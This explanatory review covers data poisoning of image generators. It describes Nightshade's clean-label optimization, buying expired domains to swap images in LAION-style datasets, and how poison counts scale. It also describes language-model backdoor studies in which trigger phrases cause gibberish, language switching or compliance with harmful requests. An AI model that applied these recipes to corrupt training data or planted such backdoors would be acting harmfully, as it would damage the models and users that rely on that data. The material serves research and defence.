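# Data poisoning of image generators: demonstrated attacks, how far they transfer, and when the whole model fails

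## How image generators are trained and where poison can enter

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and FLUX generate images from written prompts. They are trained on huge collections of captioned images, many of which come from the open web. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a poisoning attack of the same name, reports that Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 were trained on sets of 500 million to 5 billion scraped images. The people who assembled those sets did little moderation beyond automatically removing images that didn't match their captions.

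Data poisoning means deliberately adding samples to training data to change what a model learns. For an image generator, a poison sample is a picture with its caption. The attacker usually targets one concept, a word or phrase in prompts that names an object or a style, such as "dog" or "cubism". Often the attacker also picks a destination concept for the model to draw instead, so that a request for a dog produces a cat. A hundred poison samples matter far more among thousands of pictures than among millions, so a count alone is not very informative. The poison share, meaning poison samples as a fraction of all samples in the training run, relates the count to the size of the training data.

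### One picture and its caption

Much of the research on poisoning concerns latent diffusion models, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Suppose the training set holds a 512×512-pixel photograph of a dog on a beach, captioned "a dog running on a beach".

The photograph first goes through the image encoder, one half of an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks already trained to compress pictures and rebuild them. In the first public versions of Stable Diffusion, the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers at each position, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. This turns the photograph's 786,432 color values into 16,384 numbers, known as a latent. Rombach and colleagues wanted to avoid using computing power on details that viewers hardly notice, which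 account for most of the information in a photograph.

A text encoder turns the caption into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. Stable Diffusion v1 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a separate model trained on captioned pictures to give matching pictures and texts similar vectors.

Next the training program picks a random step $t$ and adds a matching amount of random noise to the latent. The denoising network receives the noisy latent, the step number and the caption's vectors, and has to predict the noise. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction:

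$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \tau(y)) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $z_t$ the noisy latent, $y$ the caption, $\tau$ the text encoder and $\epsilon_\theta$ the denoising network with its adjustable weights $\theta$. After training on enough dog pictures, the network can predict what to remove from noise when the caption mentions a dog. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt, and passes the finished latent to the autoencoder's other half, which turns it into pixels.

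The words exert their influence through cross-attention, a type of layer inside the denoising network. Each position in the image produces a query vector, and each word of the caption produces a key and a value. The layer then computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ collect the queries, keys and values and $d$ is the length of a key. Each position compares its query with every word's key, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and takes in that weighted mixture of the words' values. Researchers can plot the weights for a single word. In a healthy model's picture of a bird, the plot for "bird" lights up where the bird is. Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, treat these layers as the place where a model stores its links between text and pictures, and therefore as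 the place where poison does its damage.

Trainers normally freeze both encoders and adjust only the denoising network. Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder along with the denoiser, but Stable Diffusion used a pretrained one and kept it frozen. All the 1.x versions of Stable Diffusion use the same autoencoder, Ding and colleagues note, and the 2.x versions changed only the decoder. SDXL, a larger successor, has a retrained autoencoder. Freezing keeps poison out of the encoders, but if the image encoder is public, it also lets an attacker work out in advance what latent a given picture will produce in the victim's training run.

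### Newer designs

The denoising network described here is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks its input in stages and then expands it again. However, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, compared ten technical reports on frontier image generators from April 2025 to April 2026 and found the U-Net "effectively retired at the frontier".

Its replacement is the diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent into patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX family use a version that keeps separate weights for caption and image but joins them in a shared attention operation. This lets the caption and image influence each other, whereas the older cross-attention only lets the caption influence the image. Six of the ten reports describe text encoders from the Qwen-VL family, language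 models that also take in images. Flow matching, in which the network learns the direction that leads from noise to a picture, has also replaced noise prediction.

Token-by-token generators instead use a tokenizer to convert the picture into a sequence of codes from a fixed vocabulary, and a transformer to predict each code from the ones before it. HunyuanImage 3.0 is a hybrid that joins a token-predicting transformer to a flow-matching component that renders the image. The transformer has 80 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active at a time.

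All these systems learn from captioned pictures, so poison can enter them in much the same way. But the evidence is less up to date than the models. For example, Ding and colleagues based their analysis on the U-Net's cross-attention layers, so it does not automatically apply to a network in which text and image attend to each other jointly.

### What an attacker can reach at each stage

A commercial generator goes through several rounds of training on different data. The contents page of *SeFi-Image* (2026), a technical report on one recent model, lists pre-training, continual training, supervised fine-tuning, distillation into a faster version, and reinforcement learning.

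Training from scratch, or pre-training, uses the largest and least curated datasets. Anyone who can put pictures on the web has some chance of contributing to them. Attackers have less certain control over captions, because many trainers now discard the web text and have a model write new captions. Starting over is expensive. Shan and colleagues cite 150,000 GPU-hours, or about $600,000, for training the first Stable Diffusion.

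Developers therefore often prefer continued training, in which they update an existing model on a new and usually much smaller dataset. The Stable Diffusion v1 models are an example. Version 1-1 was trained first on the English-language part of LAION-5B, a list of several billion image links and captions compiled by the non-profit LAION, and then on 170 million high-resolution pictures. Version 1-2 continued from version 1-1 for another 515,000 steps, on a subset filtered for size, watermarks and visual appeal. Versions 1-3 and 1-4 both continued from version 1-2.

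Continued training is attractive to an attacker because it uses less data than pre-training, so the same number of poison samples makes up a larger share. Shan and colleagues trained one model from scratch on 1 million pairs and updated three existing models on 100,000 pairs each. A hundred poison samples make up about 0.01% of the larger set and 0.1% of a smaller one, but would make up less than 0.00002% of a pre-training set of 600 million pairs. However, a model in continued training has already learned from the earlier and far larger collection, and the poison has to overcome that.

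Supervised fine-tuning comes next, on smaller sets of images chosen for quality. A person may review an outsider's picture before it enters one of these sets. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), a study of pictures with logos worked into them, tested this step by asking evaluators to act as a model trainer and accept or reject each image. In private fine-tuning, someone who wants to imitate an artist may update a local copy of a model on only 10 to 20 of that artist's works. If the artist altered the files before publishing them, the artist is the "attacker" and supplies nearly the whole training set. Protective tools such as Glaze and Mist rely on this.

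Many people fine-tune a model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the main weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra matrices. These matrices fit in an add-on file that others can download and attach to their own copy of the model. An outsider can poison the pictures used to train these matrices, but the file's maker has much more power because they choose the weights that others install.

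Preference tuning usually comes late in training. In direct preference optimization, the training data are pairs of pictures for the same prompt, one marked as better, and the model learns to favor pictures like the better one. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes tuning on preferences from both people and models, followed by reinforcement learning in which reward models score the generator's own output. An attacker would try to control the pairs or votes in the first step. The second step may have no outside pictures to poison. In the method of *PromptEcho* (2026), the generator draws several images for a caption, and a frozen vision-language model scores them. These scores are then used to update the generator. Only the captions come from outside, so the remaining targets are the captions and the scoring model.

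### Attackers, poison and ways of measuring it

The most important assumption in a poisoning paper is what the attacker can access or change. Shan and colleagues assume an attacker who can add a small number of captioned images to the training set but has no access to the training code or the trained model's weights. The attacker can instead craft the poison using an open-source generator as a stand-in for the victim's model, known as a surrogate model. An ordinary internet user could meet these conditions.

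Other work assumes that the attacker is an insider or a supplier whom the victim trusts. In several early papers on backdoors (planted behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger), the attacker can rewrite the denoising steps or the training loss. This is a realistic risk for anyone who downloads a finished model from a stranger. But it is little guide to what attackers can do through scraped pictures, and success rates from the two settings should not be compared. However, Ding and colleagues cite one backdoor attack that plants its trigger through training data alone.

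Data-only attackers can use two kinds of poison. A dirty-label attack pairs pictures with visibly wrong captions, such as a photograph of a chandelier captioned "bird". A person who compared the two would notice, but web captions often come from an image's alternative text, which a browser displays only if the picture fails to load. In a clean-label attack, the picture does show a bird, but the attacker has changed its pixels too slightly for a viewer to notice, so that the image encoder turns it into a latent close to that of a chandelier. The denoising network learns from the latent, so it learns much the same thing from both attacks.

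Attack success rate is the share of generated images that no longer show the attacked concept, or that show what the attacker planted. Shan and colleagues generated 1,000 images of the attacked concept with each poisoned model and used CLIP to classify them. If CLIP puts 840 of the 1,000 images for "a photo of dog" in another category, the rate is 84%. Clean models score up to 8% on the same test because neither the generator nor the classifier is perfect, so a rate in that range doesn't show that the poison worked. The measure also ignores what replaced the dog, so an unrecognizable smear counts as much as a clear picture of a cat. In a second version of the test, 185 people rated how well each image matched its prompt. *Silent Branding Attack* instead reports how many images contain the planted logo.

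A CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text by comparing the vectors CLIP computes for them. A photograph of a bird scores higher with "a photo of a bird" than with "a photo of a chandelier", so if a poisoned model starts producing chandeliers for bird prompts, its scores on those prompts fall.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of a large batch of generated images with those of real ones, and a lower score is better. Shan and colleagues' from-scratch model, trained on 1 million pairs, had an FID of 17.5, compared with 16.8 for a version trained on the full set of 3.3 million. They considered the difference minor. FID ignores prompts, so a model that always produced realistic cats when prompted for dogs could still score well.

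### How an outsider gets pictures into the dataset

For years, researchers assumed that an attacker could get poison into a training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described a cheap way to do it.

For storage, privacy and copyright reasons, the maintainers of datasets such as LAION-400M publish a list of web addresses, each with a caption, instead of the images themselves. Each user downloads the images from those addresses, so the images can change after the list is published. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, the registration lapses, and the next buyer can serve any picture at the old address to everyone who downloads the dataset from then on.

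Carlini and colleagues checked which domains had expired and what they cost. For $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its images. To see whether people still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six domains from each, answered every request with an error message, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

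The buyer of a domain controls its pictures but not their captions, which stay fixed in the dataset's list. An attacker therefore needs to buy domains whose pictures already have the right word in their captions. For an experiment on LAION-400M, the team picked ten labels, such as "apple", and for each found 1,000 pictures that had the label in their captions and were hosted on purchasable domains. In their own copy of the data, they replaced each label's 1,000 pictures with a single unrelated image, using a different image for each label. They then trained a model on the whole dataset. For six of the ten labels, the model assigned the attacker's label to the chosen image. Each attack used 0.00025% of the dataset. The same training run included ten more attacks of equal size, which brought the total poisoned share to about 0.005%. These were meant to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter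 flag harmless pictures, and they succeeded about 90% of the time.

The study attacked a CLIP classifier, not an image generator. It tied one fixed image to one word by repeating that image a thousand times, which is a much narrower effect than changing what a generator draws whenever someone asks for an apple. For generators, the study shows only that an outsider can get pictures into the training data at low cost. Other experiments are needed to show what those pictures would do.

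Carlini and colleagues found no sign that people were using the attack. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed both owner and content, and the only suspicious case belonged to a speculator serving advertisements. Reviewers for the conference that accepted the paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The team replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked those checks.

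Maintainers have since added such checks. Six of the affected datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. LAION (2024) computed hashes for LAION-5B in early 2023 because of the study and kept them when it reissued the collection as Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion links. A downloader who compares hashes will discard any image that someone has swapped.

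The comparison is optional, however, and it can reject harmless images. It is off by default in *img2dataset*, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests in the team's log. Websites often resize and re-encode their pictures, and every such change breaks the match. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, an older collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprint. The comparison also detects only changes made after the maintainers compiled the list, so a picture that was already poisoned when they found it will still match.

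## How many training images stand behind each word, and what an attack costs

Work on classifiers, models that sort pictures into fixed categories, once suggested that large image generators were safe from poisoning. In the studies that Shan and colleagues cite, an attacker had to poison more than 5% of a classifier's training set to plant a backdoor, and more than 20% to make the classifier worse overall. One backdoor attack on a diffusion model required poisoning half of the dataset. In a training set of 600 million pictures, 5% is 30 million and 20% is 120 million. Even 1% would be 6 million, far more than an ordinary attacker could supply.

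These percentages measure the poison against the whole dataset, but Shan and colleagues argued that the poison only has to offset the clean pictures of the attacked concept, such as dogs, and of closely related concepts. Those pictures make up a tiny part of any large dataset, a property they call concept sparsity.

### Counting the pictures behind a word

To measure concept sparsity, they used LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B chosen for visual appeal, which by their count holds 600 million image-caption pairs. The captions contained 22,833 English words after invalid ones were discarded, and they treated every noun among these as a concept. A concept's word frequency is the fraction of samples whose caption contains the word. For over 92% of concepts, this is less than 0.04%, or 240,000 images. The distribution is long-tailed, with a few words appearing in a great many captions and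 most appearing in very few.

The figures are also low for words that people often use in prompts, not only for the many dictionary nouns that hardly anyone would use. The paper lists ten words that are common in Midjourney prompts. Their average word frequency is 0.07%, and six of the ten are at 0.04% or below.

Pictures captioned "puppy" also affect what a model draws for "dog". Semantic frequency therefore adds the samples for related words. Shan and colleagues ran each concept through CLIP's text encoder $\tau$ and treated two concepts $a$ and $b$ as related if their vectors were close enough:

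$$\lVert \tau(a) - \tau(b) \rVert_2 < 4.8$$

The threshold of 4.8 is based on measured distances between known synonyms. Only words within that distance count, and they all count equally. By this measure, more than 92% of concepts are each linked to less than 0.2% of the dataset, and the most common concept is linked to 4.17%.

The percentages in the table below come from Shan and colleagues. The counts are simply those percentages of 600 million.

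| Concept | Word frequency | Pictures with the word | Semantic frequency | Pictures with the word or a related one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| portrait | 0.17% | 1,020,000 | 3.28% | 19,680,000 |
| neon | 0.024% | 144,000 | 0.93% | 5,580,000 |
| dragon | 0.049% | 294,000 | 0.104% | 624,000 |
| fantasy | 0.040% | 240,000 | 0.047% | 282,000 |
| alien | 0.0087% | 52,200 | 0.012% | 72,000 |

The two measures can differ widely. "Neon" appears in fewer captions than "fantasy" but has about 20 times as many related pictures. The counts are also higher than the paper's abstract suggests. Its figure of "on the order of thousands" of samples per concept fits the small model that the team trained from scratch, but even "alien" appears in about 52,000 captions in LAION-Aesthetic.

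Both measures use only captions, and a caption can mention a dragon that the picture doesn't show. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025), which studied CLIP models rather than generators, counted a sample only if the caption contained the noun and an image-tagging model also found the object in the picture. Under that stricter rule, the number of clean pictures that teach a model what a dragon looks like would be smaller than the caption count, and the attacker's task would be easier.

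### Which LAION-Aesthetic, and what newer datasets look like

Ding and colleagues, from the same University of Chicago group, describe LAION-Aesthetics as 120 million pairs covering more than 10,000 object nouns, a fifth of the size that Shan and colleagues give. The two papers probably refer to different editions. The first edition includes 120 million pictures with a predicted aesthetic score above 7. The second is a series of overlapping subsets, and the one with scores of 5 or higher has 600 million pairs. LAION says the developers of Stable Diffusion v1 used this subset in training. The two editions' scores are evidently on different scales, since only 12 million pairs in the second edition score 6 or higher.

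The estimated cost of an attack depends on the edition. If the percentages above also held in the smaller edition, every count would be a fifth as large, and "alien" would have about 14,000 related images instead of 72,000.

More recent developers describe the same long tail in web data. *LongCat-Next* (2026), which describes a model that handles both text and pictures as tokens, reports that generic portraits and common objects make up a large fraction of web samples. Its developers gathered about 300 million pairs from many sources to cover a wider range of subjects. *WeLM-Image* (2026) also reports that common concepts dominate the web pool. Its developers balance the training data using both a vocabulary of named concepts and clusters of similar-looking images. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) supports this balancing. In its controlled experiments on image generators, adding data without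 changing the mix of concepts did not make models better at combining concepts in one picture.

Rebalancing could make rare words harder to poison if developers collect new clean pictures of rare subjects, because an attacker would then need more poison to offset them. Repeating the rare pictures they already have would also repeat any poison among them, so the ratio of poison to clean pictures would stay the same.

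### An experiment with mislabeled pictures

Shan and colleagues first tested their argument with a dirty-label attack. To turn "dog" into "cat", they took captions that mention dogs but not cats and paired them with pictures that clearly show a cat and no part of a dog. They did this for 121 concepts, made up of 91 everyday objects, 20 historical art styles and 10 digital art styles.

Shan and colleagues attacked four models. They trained one from scratch on image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, which took eight days on a single A100 GPU. The other three were pretrained models, Stable Diffusion V2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, which they updated with pairs from LAION. The table shows their average results, with the poison share calculated from the size of each training run.

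| Training run | Poison samples per concept | Poison share | Success by CLIP | Success by human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 1 million pairs | 500 | 0.05% | 77% | 82% |
| From scratch, 1 million pairs | 1,000 | 0.1% | 92% | 98% |
| Update of a pretrained model, 100,000 pairs | 750 | about 0.75% | 85% | 85% |
| Update of a pretrained model, 100,000 pairs | 1,000 | about 1% | over 90% | over 90% |

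All these shares are far below 5%, but the poison makes up a much larger share of the samples for the attacked concept. In the from-scratch run, each concept had an average of 2,260 related clean samples. Adding 500 poison samples makes the poison about 18% of the combined total, and adding 1,000 makes it about 31%. The first figure is close to the old 20% threshold and the second is above it, although that threshold came from attacks with a different aim. So the attack needs few poison samples because each concept has few clean ones, not because each mislabeled image is especially powerful.

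Even so, the poison did more damage than its share of the concept's data would suggest. A model that reproduced the proportions in its training data would draw the destination concept in roughly 18% of its pictures, but the poisoned model drew it in 77%. Part of the gap may come from how the samples were counted, because the 2,260 samples include related words, and the poison made up a larger share of the captions that contained the attacked word itself. Another reason, according to Shan and colleagues, is that ordinary pictures of dogs vary widely in composition and caption, so their effects on the model's weights partly cancel out, whereas poison samples that all show the same sort of thing push the weights in one direction.

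The pretrained models were harder to poison, having already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 clean samples, about 0.16% of a 600-million-pair dataset. If the update data had a similar mix, it contained only about 160 clean samples per concept, and the 750 poison samples would have outnumbered them by more than four to one. In the from-scratch run, clean samples outnumbered the 500 poison samples by the same ratio, yet the success rates were similar. In SDXL's example pictures, 500 poison samples had only a weak effect, and the change became obvious at 1,000. Earlier training evidently gives a model some resistance, even though the old pictures are no longer in the data.

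Art styles were easier to corrupt than objects, probably because a style shows in the whole picture and an object fills only part of it. The team also compared 15 objects with different frequencies and found that the attack worked better on the less frequent ones. Success was only weakly correlated with word frequency but strongly correlated with semantic frequency. This supports the idea that poison has to overcome related pictures as well as those captioned with the exact word. "Neon", for example, appears in few captions but would probably be harder to poison than that suggests.

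### The 2% rule

Nightshade, the optimized attack, is a clean-label one, and each of its samples also has more effect than a mislabeled picture. Shan and colleagues used it to find out how the amount of poison needed changes with the amount of clean data. They took the from-scratch setup, added more and more clean pictures related to the attacked concept, and recorded how many poison samples it took to reach a success rate above 90% by CLIP. The number rose in a straight line:

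$$n_{\text{poison}} \approx 0.02 \times n_{\text{related}}$$

Here $n_{\text{related}}$ is the number of clean samples for the concept and related concepts. The rule gives 100 poison samples for 5,000 related pictures and 2,000 for 100,000. By comparison, the dirty-label attack needed 1,000 poison samples against 2,260 related pictures, or about 44% as many, to pass 90%.

The rule rests on a narrow set of measurements, all for the from-scratch model. The plot, reprinted in Shan's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem*, has axis marks from 5,000 to 100,000 related pictures. The line is an extrapolation above that range, and below it the line seems to slightly underestimate how many poison samples an attacker needs. It gives 45 samples for an average concept, which has 2,260 related pictures, but in the main tests 50 samples succeeded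 only 70% to 80% of the time.

Subject to that caution, the estimates below, which are not in the paper, apply the rule to a pre-training set the size of LAION-Aesthetic. They set the number of poison images at 2% of the related pictures in the first table, and the time to make each one at 94 seconds, the average that Shan and colleagues report for one Titan RTX graphics card.

| Concept | Related clean pictures | Poison samples at 2% | Time on one graphics card |
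|---|---|---|---|
| alien | 72,000 | 1,440 | 38 hours |
| fantasy | 282,000 | 5,640 | 6 days |
| dragon | 624,000 | 12,480 | 14 days |
| portrait | 19,680,000 | 393,600 | 428 days |

Only "alien" lies within the range the team plotted. "Portrait" is almost 200 times the upper end of that range, so the figure of nearly 400,000 poison images shows how steeply the number needed might rise but is not a reliable forecast. The poison share is minute in both cases, at 0.00024% for "alien" and about 0.07% for "portrait".

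Getting the images into the dataset with the right captions is probably a bigger obstacle than computing time, because an attacker can rent more graphics cards. If words were as common in LAION-400M's captions as in LAION-Aesthetic's, only three or four of the 40,000 images that Carlini and colleagues could have controlled for $60 a year would have captions that mention an alien. The attacker would have to look for domains with more of these images or publish new pages and wait for a scraper to find them. Many of those pages would never enter the dataset. If one in ten did, the attacker would have to publish about 14,400 poisoned images with such captions.

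### Does a bigger dataset need more poison?

The 2% rule implies that larger datasets take more poison to attack. If a dataset doubles in size and keeps the same mix of concepts, the number of clean alien images doubles, and so does the amount of poison needed. A result from research on language models seems to contradict this.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. In the main runs, the smallest was trained on about 12 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the largest on about 260 billion. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random gibberish, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked on every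 model with 250, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

They then resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to test a different backdoor, which switches the output from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on their share. The same was true when they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

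These results don't refute the 2% rule, because a trigger is a phrase that almost never occurs in clean data. Enlarging the clean dataset therefore adds almost no examples that contradict the poisoned ones. "Dog", by contrast, occurs in a great many clean captions, each paired with an image of a dog, and a larger dataset contains more of them. For a trigger, $n_{\text{related}}$ stays close to zero however large the dataset becomes, so the attacker only needs enough examples for the model to learn the new behavior. The nearest equivalent for an image generator would be an invented word or a very rare name, and an attack on one of those might well need a near-constant number of samples, whatever the size of the dataset.

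Even for triggers and similar planted habits, the number of poisoned examples needed isn't always constant. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned language models on data meant to make them answer someone called Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, the model Qwen3-8B learned the habit from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. The minimum appeared to depend on the batch size, the number of examples the training program processes before it adjusts the weights. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect once batches averaged less than one poisoned example. That average is the poisoned share of the data times the batch size, so the share mattered in this range. With much more poison, the relationship reversed, and the model learned the habit only if the data also contained clean examples.

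An attacker who wants general damage is in a different position again. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative loss $\Delta$ followed an approximate power law in the poison share $\varepsilon$:

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

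The constants $C$ and $a$ changed with the model's size and how long it had trained. Halder and colleagues planted no trigger and attacked no particular word, and they used larger poison shares than studies of targeted attacks do. Their result is therefore more relevant to attempts to ruin a generator for every prompt by poisoning many concepts at once. It has little bearing on how many poisoned images it takes to make a generator draw cats when asked for dogs.

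The direct evidence on scaling for ordinary words in image generators is still the linear trend that Shan and colleagues measured on a model trained on about 1 million pairs. The trend fits the mechanism they propose, and the language-model results give no strong reason to expect common words to become easier to attack as datasets grow.

### The run that takes in the poison

An attacker can target a model update, which can have far fewer images for each word than the original pre-training set. Shan and colleagues put the word frequency of "dog" at 0.1%. At that rate, a pre-training set of 600 million image-caption pairs would contain about 600,000 images with "dog" in the caption, or 6,000 for each of 100 poison samples. An update on 100,000 pairs with the same mix would contain about 100 such images, or one for each poison sample. The paper doesn't include this calculation either.

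The size of the update is uncertain. The main text of the Nightshade paper and Shan's dissertation both give 100,000 pairs for each of the three pretrained models, but an appendix to the paper gives 50,000, and Ding and colleagues also cite 50,000 as the paper's setting. If 50,000 is right, the update contained only about 50 clean dog images, the 100 poison samples outnumbered them two to one, and the poison shares in the dirty-label experiment were about twice as high as the table shows.

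The 2% rule doesn't fit such an update. For 100 clean dog images, the rule would call for two poison samples, and nothing in the experiments suggests that two images could undo what a model has learned from hundreds of thousands. The pretrained models needed about 100 optimized samples or 750 to 1,000 mislabeled ones. Those numbers probably depend more on how hard it is to overwrite existing knowledge than on the few clean dog images in the update.

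The contents of the update still matter. Suppose the maker of a pet-portrait app updates a public model on 100,000 pictures, half of them of dogs. The 100 poison samples would still make up 0.1% of the data, but there would be 50,000 clean dog pictures instead of 100, and the attack would probably fail. The number of poison samples an attack needs thus depends mainly on how many clean pictures of the concept are in the same training run and how firmly the model has already learned the concept. For a common word, poisoning a routine update on general web data takes far fewer samples than poisoning pre-training, provided the attacker can get them into that particular run.

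## Nightshade: poison images that look correctly labelled

The mislabeled pictures in Shan and colleagues' first experiment were easy to spot, and an attacker needed hundreds of them. Nightshade, the same team's optimized attack, hides the mismatch between picture and label, and needs about a tenth as many samples on a model trained from scratch. For example, a poison picture labeled "dog" does show a dog, but slight changes make the image encoder map it to a latent close to those of cat pictures.

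### Why consistent pictures have more influence

For each picture and caption, the training program computes a gradient, the direction to adjust the network's weights so that the network predicts the noise in that sample slightly better. The program averages the gradients over a batch and adjusts the weights in that average direction. A sample's influence therefore depends on how large its gradient is and on whether the other gradients point the same way.

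The effects of ordinary dog pictures partly cancel out because the pictures also show different things. A terrier asleep on a sofa and a team of huskies pulling a sled both teach the model about dogs, but the first picture also shifts the model's weights toward upholstery and the second toward snow and harnesses.

If 50 gradients have the same length and direction, their sum is 50 times as long as any one of them. If $n$ gradients of that length point in unrelated directions, their sum is only about $\sqrt{n}$ times as long, so matching the first sum takes about 2,500 gradients. This arithmetic is idealized and isn't in the paper.

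If the gradients from clean pictures were completely unrelated, 20 times as many clean pictures would need only about 4.5 times as much poison, rather than the 20 times as much needed under the 2% rule. The gradients from real dog pictures are more alike than that, because the pictures all contain a dog.

### Building a poison sample

Suppose an attacker wants the word "dog" to produce cats. The attacker starts with real dog pictures and their captions. The University of Chicago's public research code, *nightshade-release*, calls for more than 500 of these pairs and selects 100.

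The attacker first looks for captions that are mostly about the dog. A caption such as "a woman in a red coat walks her dog past a bakery" would spread the picture's effect over the coat and the bakery, while "a photo of a dog" concentrates it on one word. To find such captions, the attacker passes each caption $c$ through a text encoder $\tau$ and compares the result with the vector for the bare concept:

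$$s(c) = \frac{\tau(c)\cdot\tau(\text{dog})}{\lVert\tau(c)\rVert\,\lVert\tau(\text{dog})\rVert}$$

This score, the cosine similarity, is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Shan and colleagues kept the 5,000 captions with the highest scores and randomly picked as many as they needed from those. The random selection makes it harder for a defender to repeat the procedure and find the same pictures.

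Next, for each chosen caption, the attacker uses an image generator to make a picture of a cat, called an anchor image, from a plain prompt such as "a photo of a cat". A generator given a plain prompt tends to produce typical cats, so the anchors have more in common than photographs of real cats would, and the finished poison samples shift the model's weights in a more consistent direction.

The attacker then pairs each real dog picture with an anchor and searches for a small change to the dog picture that moves its latent toward the anchor's:

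$$\min_{\delta}\;\lVert E(x+\delta)-E(x_a)\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\,x+\delta)-p,\;0\big)$$

Here $x$ is the dog picture, $\delta$ the change to its pixels, $x_a$ the anchor and $E$ the image encoder. The first term is the squared distance between the latent of the altered dog and the latent of the cat. The second is a penalty for visible changes. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to a person, and identical pictures score 0. Differences up to the limit $p$ carry no penalty, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty above that. Shan and colleagues set $p$ at 0.07.

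The search takes 500 steps. At each step, the program calculates how every pixel affects the total and adjusts the pixels to reduce it. Each image takes 94 seconds on average, so 100 poison samples would take about 2.6 hours.

The altered dog image probably doesn't have exactly the same latent as the cat image. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, explains why shifting the output of a generator's encoder requires a larger change to the pixels than shifting a face-recognition model's output by the same amount. The encoder has to preserve enough about objects, positions, colors and style to rebuild the whole image, while a face-recognition model mainly needs to represent who is in the picture.

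Finally, the attacker publishes the altered picture with its original caption. People still recognize a dog in it, and so do standard image classifiers, according to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025). But after training on enough of these samples, the denoising network links "dog" to the features of a cat.

### From research code to an app for artists

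The team also released Nightshade as a desktop app for artists who want to discourage companies from training on their work without permission. The app identifies the main subject of each picture and selects the destination concept, choices that the public research code leaves to the user. The app limits visible change using LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, while the research code caps how far any single color value may move. The University of Chicago reports that the cap gives more stable results but more visible changes.

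An individual artist may have only a few pictures of any one subject, so the app's effect depends on many users making the same substitution. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* advises, for example, making every picture of a car look like a cow to the model. If some users turned cars into cows and others turned them into chairs, their poison samples would push the model in different directions, much as clean pictures do.

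The guide asks users to check that the app has tagged the picture with the right word and to put that word in the caption, the alt text or somewhere nearby. Each picture poisons only one concept, so a photograph of a girl in a forest should have only the tag "girl". Users can also choose a higher intensity, which makes the poison stronger but usually leaves more visible marks on the artwork.

### Results when attacker and victim share an encoder

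Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on the same four models they had used to test mislabeled pictures, one trained from scratch and three updated. In the main tests, the attacker made the poison with the target model's image encoder. This is realistic for Stable Diffusion, whose encoder anyone can download. Poison made with a different model also works, though less well.

The team again measured success with CLIP and the 185 human raters, and also asked people whether the images that still passed as the attacked concept were usable. The poison shares in the table are calculated from the size of each training run, assuming 100,000 pairs for the updates.

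| Poison samples | Share of 1 million pairs | Share of 100,000 pairs | Attack success rate | Usable images among those still judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0025% | 0.025% | – | 40% |
| 50 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 70% to 80% | 20% |
| 200 | 0.02% | 0.2% | over 84% | – |

In the from-scratch run, 50 Nightshade samples made up about 2% of the samples for an average concept and its related words, compared with about 18% for the mislabeled pictures that had a similar effect. The difference was smaller on the pretrained models, where 200 Nightshade samples worked about as well as 750 mislabeled ones.

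The usability scores show that the success rate understates the damage. With 50 samples, 20% to 30% of the images still passed as the attacked concept, but people found only a fifth of those usable. Together, these figures suggest that only roughly 4% to 6% of requests for a dog would produce a usable picture of one, though the estimate combines two different kinds of judgment. An attack may therefore make a word nearly useless before the model reliably draws the destination concept.

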